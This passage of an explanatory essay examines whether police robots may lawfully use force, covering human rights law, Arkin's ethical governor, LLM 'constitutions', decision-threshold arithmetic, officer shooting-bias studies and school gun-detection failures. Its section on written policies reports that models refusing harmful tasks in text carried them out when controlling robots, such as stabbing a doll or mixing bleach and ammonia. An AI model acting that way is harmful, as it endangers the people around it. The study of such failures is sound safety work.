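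That treaty forbids "arbitrarily" depriving anyone of life, and the answer depends largely on what "arbitrarily" means. If a killing is arbitrary only when it is unnecessary or disproportionate, a machine with good enough judgement could comply, and Heyns's objection would weaken as machines improved. But better software would not make a machine comply if a killing is also arbitrary whenever nobody has considered the individual case. The committee's definition gives this second reading some support, because it mentions injustice and a lack of due process as well as necessity and proportionality. However, it does not say that a human must decide, so Heyns's conclusion is a serious interpretation of the law rather than a settled rule.

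*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, also accepts that autonomous weapons might be able to follow the rules of combat, but argues that people should still make the decisions in which values conflict.

The wording of the UN principles also supports Heyns. The principles are addressed to "law enforcement officials", meaning officers who exercise police powers. They require governments to choose officers with suitable moral and psychological qualities, and forbid punishing an officer who properly refuses an order to use force. These provisions assume that the person holding the weapon has a conscience and can refuse. A government could answer that the robot is only a weapon used by a named officer. That officer would then have to make the judgements the principles require, so the government could not delegate them to the robot.

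### Is a robot just another weapon?

The simplest view of remote-controlled robots, given in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police* (Stanley, 2016), is that it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer kills with a robot, a gun or a fist. Judges will ask whether the person posed an imminent threat and whether lethal force was a reasonable last resort. On this view, the legality of killing Micah Johnson depends on whether the Dallas police could lawfully have used lethal force against him at all, not on their use of a robot.

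Stanley allows two exceptions. A weapon may be unconstitutional if it causes suffering that shocks the conscience, or if it is so unreliable that it is likely to harm other people. The second exception could apply to software, since a robot that often confused torches with handguns might be an unlawful weapon even if it were right in the case before the court. Stanley calls force by fully autonomous robots "an entirely separate issue", so the argument doesn't show that a machine may make the decision to use force.

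Using a robot changes the facts to which judges apply the law, even when an officer controls it remotely. The standard of a "reasonable officer on the scene" is awkward to apply to an operator who is miles away. An officer three metres from a man with a knife may be in mortal danger, but an operator watching him on a screen is not, and if nobody else is near the man, the main reason for shooting him is gone. The operator may also understand less of what is happening because, as Stanley notes, a robot's cameras do not give the all-round awareness of someone who is there.

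*Policing Police Robots* asks whether judges should defer to robots as they do to officers. Courts excuse some of officers' wrong decisions because frightened people make mistakes under stress. An intelligent machine feels neither fear nor anger, so Joh wonders whether the law should allow it a narrower range of force. This seems right as far as emotion is concerned, but a machine can still be short of time. If a gunman is about to shoot a hostage, the machine has no more time to gather evidence than an officer would.

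Sinclair proposes a compromise in which more autonomous machines would carry less lethal weapons. A remote-controlled or semi-autonomous device with a human partner could use deadly force where an officer could. An autonomous one working with an officer could use tools meant to be less lethal, but should not carry weapons designed only to kill. The scheme limits the damage from mistakes but relies on the distinction between lethal and less-lethal weapons, which Joh considers unclear. At least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers, so an autonomous robot with a Taser would still sometimes kill people.

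### Which rules carry over to robots?

Isaacs and colleagues offer a more systematic answer, which they call regulatory parity. They divide police rules into those that constrain officers and those that empower them. Constraints exist because police can do harm, and the harm is usually the same when a robot does it. Someone held for three hours without good reason loses three hours whether an officer or a robot guards the door. Powers often exist because officers work in danger and need some latitude, and this reason mostly doesn't apply when no officer is present.

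To decide whether a rule should apply to robots, they ask whether we want robots to do the job at all, whether there is reason to give robots the same latitude as officers, and whether the harm the rule addresses also arises with robots. Their examples come from American law.

| Rule for officers | Reason for it | Should it apply to robots? |
|---|---|---|
| They need reasonable suspicion to stop someone | Prevents arbitrary detention | Yes |
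| They must tell people they arrest about their rights | Prevents coercion | Yes, and the risk may be greater |
| They may pat down someone they have stopped | Protects the officer from hidden weapons | Probably not |
| They may search a home for other people during an arrest | Protects officers and others in the home | Perhaps only if others may be present |
| They may use force against someone who shoots at them | Protects the officer's life | Not to protect the robot |

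Like the power to search a home, the power to shoot has more than one purpose. *Garner* allows deadly force to protect "the officer" or "others", and only the first reason disappears when a robot goes in alone. Under parity, police would therefore have a narrower power to use force through robots, limited to protecting people.

Isaacs and colleagues think the rules for officers are already too weak, so copying them for robots would not be enough. They reject autonomous lethal weapons for police outright and see a strong case against arming police robots at all. If a city arms its robots anyway, they want far stricter standards than officers face. They say operators should have to de-escalate, and lawmakers might allow robotic force only where it replaces lethal force with something milder. The weapon should stay locked until a supervisor approves its use, and every use should get an independent,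 public review.

Some latitude may still be justified because officers often stand near the robot or arrive soon after it, and someone able to shoot the robot could also shoot them. Police could regain most of the old power to use force by claiming that officers were on their way. The UN requirement that a threat be imminent limits that claim, because officers who are still minutes away can usually stay behind cover.

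### A man fires at an unaccompanied robot

Suppose a police robot with a gun and a Taser is patrolling a fenced scrapyard at night. A man fires three shots at it with a pistol. The nearest officer is ten minutes away, and the robot's cameras show nobody else.

If he had fired at an officer, she could lawfully have shot back under any of the rules above, but the robot has no life to defend. Principle 9 requires a threat of death or serious injury, Article 2 covers defending a person from violence, and *Garner* concerns physical harm to officers or others. Isaacs and colleagues say that shooting at a robot "hardly justifies" using force on the shooter. Joh reaches the same answer if the robot is merely property, because the law ranks life above property, but notes that courts might come to treat robots as something between property and people. Some scholars already want laws against cruelty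 to robots, like those that protect animals, but such laws would not give a robot the right to kill someone who damaged it.

Whether the robot may use a Taser is harder to decide. Joh suggests that a robot might use proportionate non-lethal force to save itself, perhaps with human authorisation. Arresting the man is a better reason than saving the robot, since he has committed a crime and is armed. But the robot can first take cover, tell him it belongs to the police, and follow him until officers and a negotiator arrive. If the Taser is acceptable only as a substitute for lethal force, as Isaacs and colleagues propose, the police cannot use it yet, because nobody has grounds to shoot him.

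Small changes in the facts could reverse these answers. If there are occupied houses behind the robot, his next shot may hit someone inside. If he climbs the fence and walks towards a crowded bus stop with the pistol raised, police may have grounds to stop him, with lethal force if nothing less would work. His earlier shots are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because someone willing to shoot a machine may not be willing to shoot a person. He may also have fired in panic when an armed robot approached him in the dark. If he did, American courts would face the question *Barnes* left open, whether it matters that the police created the danger.

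An engineer could easily give the robot a rule never to use force to protect itself. To handle the other versions, the robot would have to work out where the bullets might go, who was in the houses and what the man meant to do at the bus stop. It would also have to notice if someone else was in the line of fire, such as a wounded night watchman who had crawled behind it for shelter, because the next shot at the robot could kill him.

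## How could rules and values about force be built into a robot?

A ban on using force to protect the robot itself is easier to program than most rules on force. Researchers have explored several ways to build in the others. They can write constraints that block certain actions, build legal limits into the software that plans a robot's movements, train software on past decisions, or give a general-purpose AI model a policy in ordinary English. With each method, someone still has to decide how certain the robot must be before it uses force.

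### A veto on the weapon

The best-known set of explicit constraints is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed for military robots in 2009. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, a 2018 survey, researchers generally credit them with the first working ethical reasoning in a machine. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, so it can stop any shot.

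It takes in the proposed attack, the robot's perceptions (each with a label, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty), any outside intelligence, and a list of constraints. The laws of war sit in a permanent memory that two people must unlock to change, and the rules for the current mission sit in a temporary one. The governor then works through four checks:

1. Has the robot identified the target with at least the certainty required for this mission?
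2. Does any prohibition apply, such as the ban on attacking hospitals? If so, the robot may not fire.
3. Does any obligation apply, such as an order to engage enemy convoys? If not, the robot may not fire.
4. Which weapon and release point would destroy the target with the least other damage, and is that damage acceptable given the target's importance?

Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. In one test, it blocked a drone's proposed attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, a convoy had stopped near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb where the blast would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

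The designers of both tests assumed that accurate identification would eventually be possible, and tested only what the drone did after it had correctly identified what was in front of it. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the robot has to classify a situation correctly before any coded rule can apply to it. In the car park case, a governor with a certainty requirement of 80 per cent would convert "handgun, 84 per cent" into the statement that the man is armed, and every later check would apply its rules correctly to that false premise.

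A high confidence score is not much protection against mistakes. In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, Colledanchise (2021) showed a commercial object detector a printed picture of a fire extinguisher, and it reported a fire extinguisher with 94 per cent confidence. Colledanchise also imagines a police drone that enters an abandoned building, sees a woman shoot a man with a rifle, and fires a Taser at her. Its detection is accurate, but it mistakes a game of airsoft, which is played with replica guns, for an attack.

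Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the architecture was meant to work beyond the military, and a later version oversees conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The architecture may well transfer to policing, but its rules do not. The third check tests for a duty to attack, whereas police law mostly permits force and seldom requires it. Asaro points out that killing can be an objective in itself for the military, but never for the police. The fourth check uses the military version of proportionality, which leaves out harm to the target.

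Military tests of AI models have the same bias. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests models partly against an American doctrine that sets thresholds for acceptable civilian casualties. *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* (2023) argues that the debate about autonomous weapons takes place within a "killing paradigm", which fits law enforcement badly.

A police governor would need a different third check, one that determines whether someone is in imminent danger and whether anything milder would work. A list of prohibitions is not enough to determine this. The veto would still be useful for firm limits, such as never firing when a bystander is behind the suspect, provided the robot can detect the bystander.

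### Planning around self-defence law

A veto applies only after the robot has proposed a harmful action. Engineers could also build legal limits into the planning software, where they would apply earlier. A planner typically generates many possible routes, discards those that break a constraint, such as hitting an obstacle, and picks the best of the rest. An engineer could make the planner rank routes lower if they risk frightening someone, so that the robot would take a longer route to avoid doing so.

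*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) sets out some of the law that rules about force could draw on, though it considers when a person may lawfully damage a robot, not when a robot may use force on a person. It describes each case of self-defence by the threat, the protector and the person or thing protected, so a case in which someone kicks a robot out of fear is written (robot, human, self). American law requires that the person reasonably believe physical harm is imminent and respond proportionately. Because a robot is property, even a fairly small threat can justify destroying it.

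They built no planner and ran no experiment, so their results are legal arguments, invented cases and recommendations to the industry. The cases still show how a robot that follows sensible rules can give someone reason to feel attacked. In one, a robot follows a tired pedestrian home at night, keeping a considerate distance, and then speeds up to overtake. In another, a robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down, which its designers meant to be reassuring. Copying human manners may not help either. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but trusted a person more when the person approached slowly.

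For a police robot, such a mistake would have worse consequences than damage to the machine. If the robot frightened a man into hitting it and then recorded the blow as hostile behaviour, the record would be evidence against him even though the robot had provoked the blow. A planner that kept the robot at a distance and within sight could prevent some of these confrontations.

A robot defending one person from another would be written as the triple (human, robot, other human). Zhu and colleagues leave robots as protectors to future work, and suspect that the legal justification may be much narrower for robots than for people. Writing it this way also doesn't solve the main difficulty, because the planner still needs an input for how dangerous the first human is.

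### Learning from past cases

Machine learning seems to avoid this difficulty because nobody has to define a threat. Engineers collect examples, and people or records supply the right answers. The software then finds patterns that connect the examples to the answers, so the result depends on what counts as a right answer.

Software trained to copy officers will learn their mistakes along with their skill. If it is trained instead on which uses of force reviewers accepted, it will learn the limits of the law, including the latitude courts give to frightened officers, which is not justified for a robot. Force reports are also unrepresentative of police work, with too few examples of restraint, because an officer who talks a man into putting down a knife may never file one. When an officer shoots a man who reached into his jacket, the report can record what was in the pocket but not what the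 man would have done if the officer had not fired.

Body-camera footage is plentiful but can be less objective than it looks. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) reports that 814 officers in a year-long London trial made 48,281 recordings totalling 12,212 hours. Investigators and prosecutors often could not watch the footage, and reviewers mostly look at recordings of incidents and complaints. Even a correct description of footage is, in the paper's words, "faithful to the record, not necessarily to what happened". For example, the camera faces away from the officer, so it may show a man flinching but not the raised baton that made him flinch.

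Somebody must also label the footage. When Mustafa and Husain tested AI systems for this on 27 British recordings, even the best one attributed more than a quarter of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker. A bystander's threat could therefore enter the training data as the suspect's. People produced the study's reference labels by correcting suggestions from two AI models, and Mustafa and Husain warn that this can anchor people's judgement, especially about force and restraint.

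People who label footage without help may disagree. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (2026) models community perspectives on whether officers were respectful, and agreeing on whether a movement is furtive is probably no easier than agreeing on whether a tone is rude. Asaro gives a practical reason to prefer the public's reading of a gesture to that of police experts. If the experts' reading is used, people cannot know when they are making a threatening gesture.

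Asaro also worries about self-fulfilling predictions. If officers often approached a certain kind of person aggressively and met resistance, software trained on those encounters would predict resistance from similar people. The robot would arrive prepared for resistance, and its behaviour might provoke it. A police force could reduce these problems by paying a varied panel to judge a balanced set of encounters, including ones that ended peacefully. The police would then be choosing the robot's values when they chose the panel.

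### A written policy for an AI model

When asked in 2009 whether they could build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine, roboticists replied that the laws were "in English – how the heck do you program that?" That objection largely no longer applies, because large AI models can take instructions in English and apply them to camera images.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a model a "constitution", a list of written rules placed ahead of each request. They then asked it whether particular instructions to a robot, such as crushing rubbish with a child standing close by, would break the rules. With the best constitution, the model agreed with human judges in 84.3 per cent of cases, more often than it did without any rules. The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old, and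 the questions concerned kitchens, workplaces and science-fiction dilemmas rather than police work.

They also had a model improve the rules. It invented a situation in which a rule gave the wrong result, wrote an amendment, and repeated the process. Asimov's ban on injuring humans would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version required the robot to minimise harm instead. Such amendments raised one constitution's agreement with people from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. But they tended to make rules more general, which is a problem for a force policy because a robot told to minimise harm has to make the judgement that the rule was supposed to settle.

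A force policy for such a model might resemble the military checkpoint policy in *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026). That policy forbids violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, requires an attempt at de-escalation first, and has the system keep watching if someone's intent is ambiguous. These are good rules, and close to what human rights law requires of police, but no sensor can confirm intent directly. Continuing to watch protects the man with the torch, but a hostage could die while the robot waits.

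A model may also understand a rule and fail to act on it. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five harmful tasks. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" when the table held a knife, a loaf and a baby doll. Another was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73 per cent of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but 19 per cent of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot using its camera views. Naming the objects for them made no real difference. Six of the models then controlled a physical robot in the same way and refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none on the physical robot.

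The timing of the refusals is also a bad sign for police work. Only 12 of the 214 refusals came after the physical robot had started the task, which suggests that the models checked for harm at the beginning and rarely again. An officer has to keep checking, because the suspect may surrender at any moment.

None of these tasks involved force against a living person, and each had only one wording. The models also had no written policy forbidding the tasks, and a constitution might have helped. Sermanet and colleagues go further and propose, but did not build, a separate, protected module that would check every instruction against the rules before the robot carries it out. The module would be much like Arkin's governor, with English sentences instead of logical formulas, and it would also depend on correct perception.

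The robot would also have to resist people who try to trick it. Sermanet and colleagues found that reminding a model that it is in the real world, not a game, can help. This reminder makes sense when a user is lying to the robot, but it would be wrong in the airsoft building.

There is little evidence on how models handle police rules. Military researchers can use *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested commercial models on 75 questions written from the manuals of South Korea's national police. The models did poorly, especially when they had to give recommendations based on facts. But most of the questions concerned investigations, and the models were of the GPT-4 generation and answered without seeing the manuals. A current model given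 the relevant policy would probably do better, at least on written questions.

### How certain must the robot be?

Whatever method engineers choose, they need a decision threshold, and they can derive a simple one by comparing expected harms. Let p be the probability that a person is dangerous, H the harm of using force on someone harmless, and L the harm of failing to stop someone dangerous.

If the robot uses force, the person is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. If it holds back, the person is dangerous with probability p, so the expected harm is p × L. Using force does less harm when

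(1 − p) × H < p × L.

Adding p × H to both sides gives H < p × (H + L), so the robot should act only if

p > H / (H + L).

Only the ratio of the two harms matters. In the car park case, where the software puts the chance of a gun at 84 per cent, three ratios give these results:

| Which error is worse | Threshold | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop a dangerous person is 4 times as bad (L = 4H) | 20% | Fires the Taser |
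| Harming a harmless person is 4 times as bad (H = 4L) | 80% | Fires the Taser |
| Harming a harmless person is 9 times as bad (H = 9L) | 90% | Holds its fire |

The result changes when H is 5.25 times L. Two designers could agree on every fact about the car park, but if one chose a ratio of 5 and the other a ratio of 6, only the first one's robot would fire. They can use research to find out how often Tasers kill and how often armed men shoot, but they have to make a moral judgement about how many missed attackers are as bad as one innocent person hurt. A designer who picks 80 per cent just because it sounds cautious is still making that judgement.

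The formula's terms are explicit, but it leaves out a lot. To begin with, the software's 84 per cent is the probability that the person has a gun, not that they are dangerous. If one in ten people holding a real gun on such calls were about to shoot, p would be about 8 per cent, and the robot should hold its fire at any of the thresholds in the table.

The formula also leaves out the harm done when the robot uses force on someone who really is dangerous. If that harm is D, and D is smaller than L, the threshold becomes H / (H + L − D). With H = 4L and D equal to half of L, the threshold rises from 80 to 89 per cent.

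Rights are harder to include. A robot that only adds up harms would count an innocent man's injury as acceptable if it saved others from enough harm, but he has a claim not to be hurt that does not depend on the total. A designer can turn some rights into prohibitions that apply regardless of probability, as the governor does. However, a robot is never completely certain, so prohibiting any risk to innocent people would rule out all force.

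The robot should also compare firing with the best alternative to force, not just with doing nothing, so L should be the harm that would remain after that alternative. If the robot can remove nine tenths of the danger by standing between the man and the woman, the ratio rises from 4 to 40 and the threshold rises to about 98 per cent.

The formula also ignores how reliable p is. It treats an estimate of 84 per cent from one blurred image at dusk the same as an estimate of 84 per cent from ten seconds of clear video. If the software's scores are too high in poor light, an object scored at 84 per cent may have only a 50 per cent chance of being a gun. Engineers can test for this by checking whether about 84 in every 100 objects with that score are guns, but they have to do it in the conditions where the robot will work.

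Finally, the robot can often wait. Three more seconds of video might reduce the figure from 84 per cent to 5, as zooming in does for the drone pilot in the remote-controlled version. Waiting makes sense when new information could change the decision and little harm is likely in the meantime, so it makes less sense if the man is aiming at someone.

### Can a machine understand "threat" and "reasonable"?

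The formula assumes that a machine can estimate p. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) doubts this. He argues that software might learn to recognise raised hands, but that the legal guidelines on force pose much subtler problems. He called on researchers to adopt a moratorium on designing robots that use violence against people.

Asaro argued that to recognise a threat, a machine must understand both what an object could physically do and what the person means to do with it. Almost any object can be a weapon, including a crutch or a hammer, but few are ever used as one. Context matters too, since a toy gun has a different meaning in a bank than in the toy section of a shop. Asaro thought this kind of understanding was nearly impossible for any technology then in sight. He added that even with an excellent statistical prediction, you would not know how a particular person will act, or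 why.

AI models now routinely interpret words like "reasonable", and there is some evidence that they do it much as people do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared how 26 models and 500 people answered questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers differed statistically from the people's but broadly tracked them.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) points out that a model's judgements can shift in the same direction as people's when the facts change, even if its scores don't mean the same thing as theirs. A model might correctly rate a raised knife as more threatening than a lowered one but rate both too high, which matters if a robot acts once the rating passes a threshold. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), models given videos recommended calling the police even when no crime was taking place, and they often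 disagreed with one another. Those models are old, but the study shows that a model can be reluctant to call something a crime and still recommend calling the police.

More recent experiments with robots are more troubling. Sun and colleagues found that none of the 174 transcripts in which models put a can on a burner mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models named these dangers when asked in text. One model read the labels on ammonia and bleach in 21 trials and tried to mix them in 18.

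Asaro's claim that machines cannot interpret these terms now looks too strong. But a written scenario is easier to interpret than a real scene, because its author has already decided which facts to mention. A robot in a car park has to notice for itself that the man is kneeling beside an injured woman, and change what it does as a result. Better models do less to weaken Asaro's point about prediction, which concerns what we owe to a person as well as how accurately we can guess.

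### Who should set the values?

Somebody has to choose the ratio, write the policy and pick the people who label the examples. If nobody does so deliberately, the company that made the model has largely made these choices already. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* found that the models' answers tended to favour governments and corporations, and were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. If a police robot relied on its model's default standard of "reasonable" force, those leanings would carry into every encounter. Vendors know best what their systems can do, which is a good reason to make them explain and test the settings, but not a reason to let them choose the settings.

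Police know things that outsiders do not, such as how quickly a man with a knife can cross a room. But if police write the rules alone, they set the limits of their own power. The Policing Project, an American group that works on police accountability, wants a moratorium on robots using any force, lethal or less-lethal, partly because police already face too little oversight and too little liability when they do wrong. Designers tend to consult the police first because the police are their customers. Mustafa and Husain met with two police staff to work out what their video system should do, and acknowledge that they involved neither affected communities nor experts in civil liberties or defence law.

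Elected bodies have the best claim to decide how much risk innocent people should bear, and San Francisco's supervisors have shown that they can write a clear prohibition. Besides voting, the public can contribute by, for example, judging which gestures look threatening or reviewing test cases before a robot goes into service. Asaro argues that communities should help set the standards for force, and that leaving them out would make their relations with the police more hostile. Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend a universal constitution, since rules have to fit local law and culture. They want people to review and edit every rule before a robot uses it. Local rules should still comply with human rights law, which a city cannot override by vote.

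A sensible division of the work would have legislators set the prohibitions and the ratio, police and residents test them on realistic cases, and the vendor publish how the system implements them. But legislators may not want to state a ratio. A council that adopted a threshold of 80 per cent would be accepting that one in five of the people who only just met it would be harmless. It could avoid saying so by requiring the robot to act "reasonably", but an engineer would then have to choose the number.

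## Would a robot make fewer mistakes than a police officer?

A council choosing between sending an officer and sending a robot needs error rates for both, ideally from the same encounters, but such figures don't seem to exist. Psychologists have measured how often officers shoot the wrong person in a computer game, and schools have found how often software mistakes harmless objects for guns, but these tasks are too different to compare directly. The evidence suggests that a robot could avoid some mistakes officers make out of fear and haste, but would make others that few officers make. The total number of mistakes also depends on whether police use force more readily when they are not in danger.

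### Officers in a shooting game

In the usual experiment, a player sees a series of photographs of streets and parks, and then a man appears in one of them, holding something. The player presses one button to shoot if it is a gun and another to hold fire if it is a phone or a wallet. *Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared 237 American police officers with 127 members of the public. Each player saw 100 images of men, half black and half white. Half the men of each race were armed, and players had 850 milliseconds to respond to each image.

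Officers and civilians together pressed the wrong button in 4.7 per cent of trials and ran out of time in another 4.8 per cent. The officers were faster than the civilians and better at telling guns from other objects.

Race affected the officers mainly by changing their speed. Those from Denver took 560 milliseconds on average to shoot an armed black man and 572 to shoot an armed white man. They took longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed black man (653 milliseconds) than an unarmed white man (637). Civilians showed a similar pattern, but they also needed less evidence of a gun to shoot a black man than a white man. This lower threshold was weak among the Denver officers and absent in a sample of officers from 14 states. Correll and colleagues suggest that training helps officers override a stereotype that still slows them down. The effect on speed was larger among officers who worked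 in big cities or reported more violent crime in their districts.

Other studies give a less reassuring picture of training. Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026), in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, gave 208 German officers and 237 civilians a version with white and Arab men, and found about the same bias in both groups. Players were faster and more accurate when an armed man was Arab, but they were not detectably more likely to shoot an unarmed Arab than an unarmed white man. Their bias was mostly in failing to shoot armed white men. *Pulling away from the trigger* reports a similar pattern with black and white targets. The bias among the German officers was spread across the whole sample, so a police force couldn't remove it by dismissing a few people. Earlier studies of officers, which Stelter and colleagues review, range from clear bias against black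 or Arab men to none, and a few found bias in favour of black men.

### From the game to the street

The game leaves out most of what makes a real decision hard. Correll's players had to treat every armed man as an imminent threat, so they never judged his intentions, gave a warning or chose a less lethal weapon. Half the men they saw had guns, a far higher share than an officer meets on patrol.

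The scoring also encouraged players to shoot. They gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and lost 40 for sparing him, so L in the threshold formula is 50. They gained 5 points for sparing an unarmed man and lost 20 for shooting him, so H is 25. A player who wants to win should therefore shoot whenever the chance of a gun is above 25/75, or one in three. A police force would find that threshold hard to defend. The experiment is good evidence about how race changes a quick decision, but 4.7 per cent is not an estimate of how often officers shoot the wrong person.

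Correll and colleagues cite US Department of Justice figures, published in 2001, in which black suspects were about five times as likely per head as white suspects to be killed by police. Records of real shootings have the opposite weakness, because it is difficult to separate the effect of the suspect's race from the effects of poverty, crime rates and where officers patrol.

Eye-tracking studies are a little more realistic, because some use video, virtual reality or live fire. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* reviews 15 of them and finds that officers who decide correctly tend to look at the suspect's hands. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased their attention to the object in his hand from 18 to 71 per cent as the scene developed. This skill seems easy to give a robot, which can keep one camera on the hands and another on everything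 else. But some objects are misleading even when watched closely. Colledanchise mentions three Swedish officers who shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun, and a robot watching his hands could have made the same mistake.

### Software that looks for guns

Most experience with automatic weapon detection comes from American schools. The software examines images from existing security cameras and raises an alert when it finds something like a gun. Hundreds of school buildings may use such software, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), but there is little or no evidence that it has ever prevented a shooting. The companies that sell it publish few accuracy figures, so most of what outsiders know comes from failures reported in the news.

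Some of these failures are false negatives. On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing another student and then himself. The school's detection system, made by Omnilert, was running but raised no alert. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a wounded survivor has sued Omnilert. The company says that none of the cameras running its software had a view of the gun. That may be true, but the system still did not protect the students. Unlike a fixed camera, a robot could move to get a better view, but probably not within 17 seconds.

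False positives seem to be far more common. A middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a system from another company, ZeroEyes, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that human analysts at ZeroEyes check each alert before it goes to the school or the police, and that this check apparently failed too. The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the way the student held the clarinet may have mattered.

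### Why most alarms can be false

Even an excellent detector will mostly raise false alarms if it searches for something rare. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 is armed, and that a detector flags 99 per cent of armed people and 1 per cent of unarmed people. In a crowd of 100,000, it would flag 99 of the 100 armed people and 999 of the 99,900 unarmed people. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be correct.

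The detector's accuracy hasn't changed in the other rows of this table. Only the share of armed people has.

| People who are armed | Correct alarms per 100,000 people | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |

A robot that scans everyone in a shopping street fits the first row. One that answers a call about a man with a gun may fit the third, depending on how often such calls are accurate. A test in which half the people are armed, like the shooting game, would therefore make a detector look far better than it would be on patrol.

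The same arithmetic applies to people. An officer who misjudged 5 per cent of both armed and unarmed people would be right in only about 2 per cent of alarms in that first crowd. Officers avoid this because they know that hardly anyone is armed, so they want a lot of evidence before they conclude that someone has a gun. Engineers can build the same knowledge into software, but they need to know the share of people who are armed in each place where the robot works.

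A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. If another equally good detector re-examined the 1,098 people flagged in the first crowd, it would flag about 98 armed people and 10 unarmed ones, and 91 per cent of its alarms would be right. In practice the second checker often looks at the same blurred picture and makes the same mistake, as the analysts who passed the clarinet did. A robot that went to look from another angle would be a much better second check.

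### A packet of crisps in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice, holding a packet of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged the packet as a possible gun and sent an alert at 7.04 pm. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), two school system safety officials and one from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7.06. At 7.17 the principal reported the alert anyway to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7.23.

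IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* describes a lawsuit that four teenagers filed in November 2026. They allege that officers, many with their guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed and searched them. No court has yet ruled on the lawsuit.

A state inspector general investigated the principal's mistake. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone, which could hide the later message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The students' lawyer, however, says the principal overrode the cancellation.

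The software's confidence is also worrying. According to the complaint, it was 90 per cent, higher than the 84 per cent in the imagined case of the torch, and Omnilert's own staff approved the picture before passing it on. A company spokesperson attributed the error to the light on the packet and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand. The school system says that all alerts are based on objects, not on individuals. If the inspector general is right, that description is incomplete, because the way someone holds an object can make the software treat it as a gun.

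Thousands of alerts have gone out since the county bought the system in 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent of them required a call to the police. Some of the others may still have been correct, since a camera can detect a real gun worn by a school police officer. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). If that figure and the inspector general's count of 9,500 cameras are both correct, each camera causes a false alarm about once every two years, so staff can get a dozen false alarms a day even if the software is rarely wrong at any one camera.

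Omnilert says it designed the system to pass on anything that could be a gun, because missing a real one is the worst possible outcome. Such a low decision threshold is sensible if a false alarm only means a trained person spends a minute checking a photograph. The same threshold is dangerous if an alert can bring armed officers, and it would be indefensible if an alert could fire a Taser. A police robot that detects guns would need a separate threshold for each action it might take, with a much higher one for using force than for taking a closer look.

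Both sides of the argument about robots can use this case. Three people with a photograph corrected the software within two minutes, and a fully delegated system would have had nobody to correct it. But armed officers then treated the boys as dangerous, although several of their colleagues had received the cancelled alert. An unarmed drone could have gone first and shown that the supposed gun was a packet of crisps, without anyone pointing a weapon at the students.

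### What newer models might change

These detectors, which search individual images for people and the objects around them, are a poor guide to future robots. A current vision and language model can process a whole video clip, the words of the emergency call and the setting together. Like a sensible officer, it might give some weight to the fact that four teenagers were sitting on benches outside their school, waiting for a lift.

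Whether it would act on that knowledge is less certain, since the models that controlled robots for Sun and colleagues overlooked dangers they could identify in text. No published test seems to have compared a current model with trained officers in the same police encounters. Without one, it is equally unsafe to assume that the models would fail or succeed.

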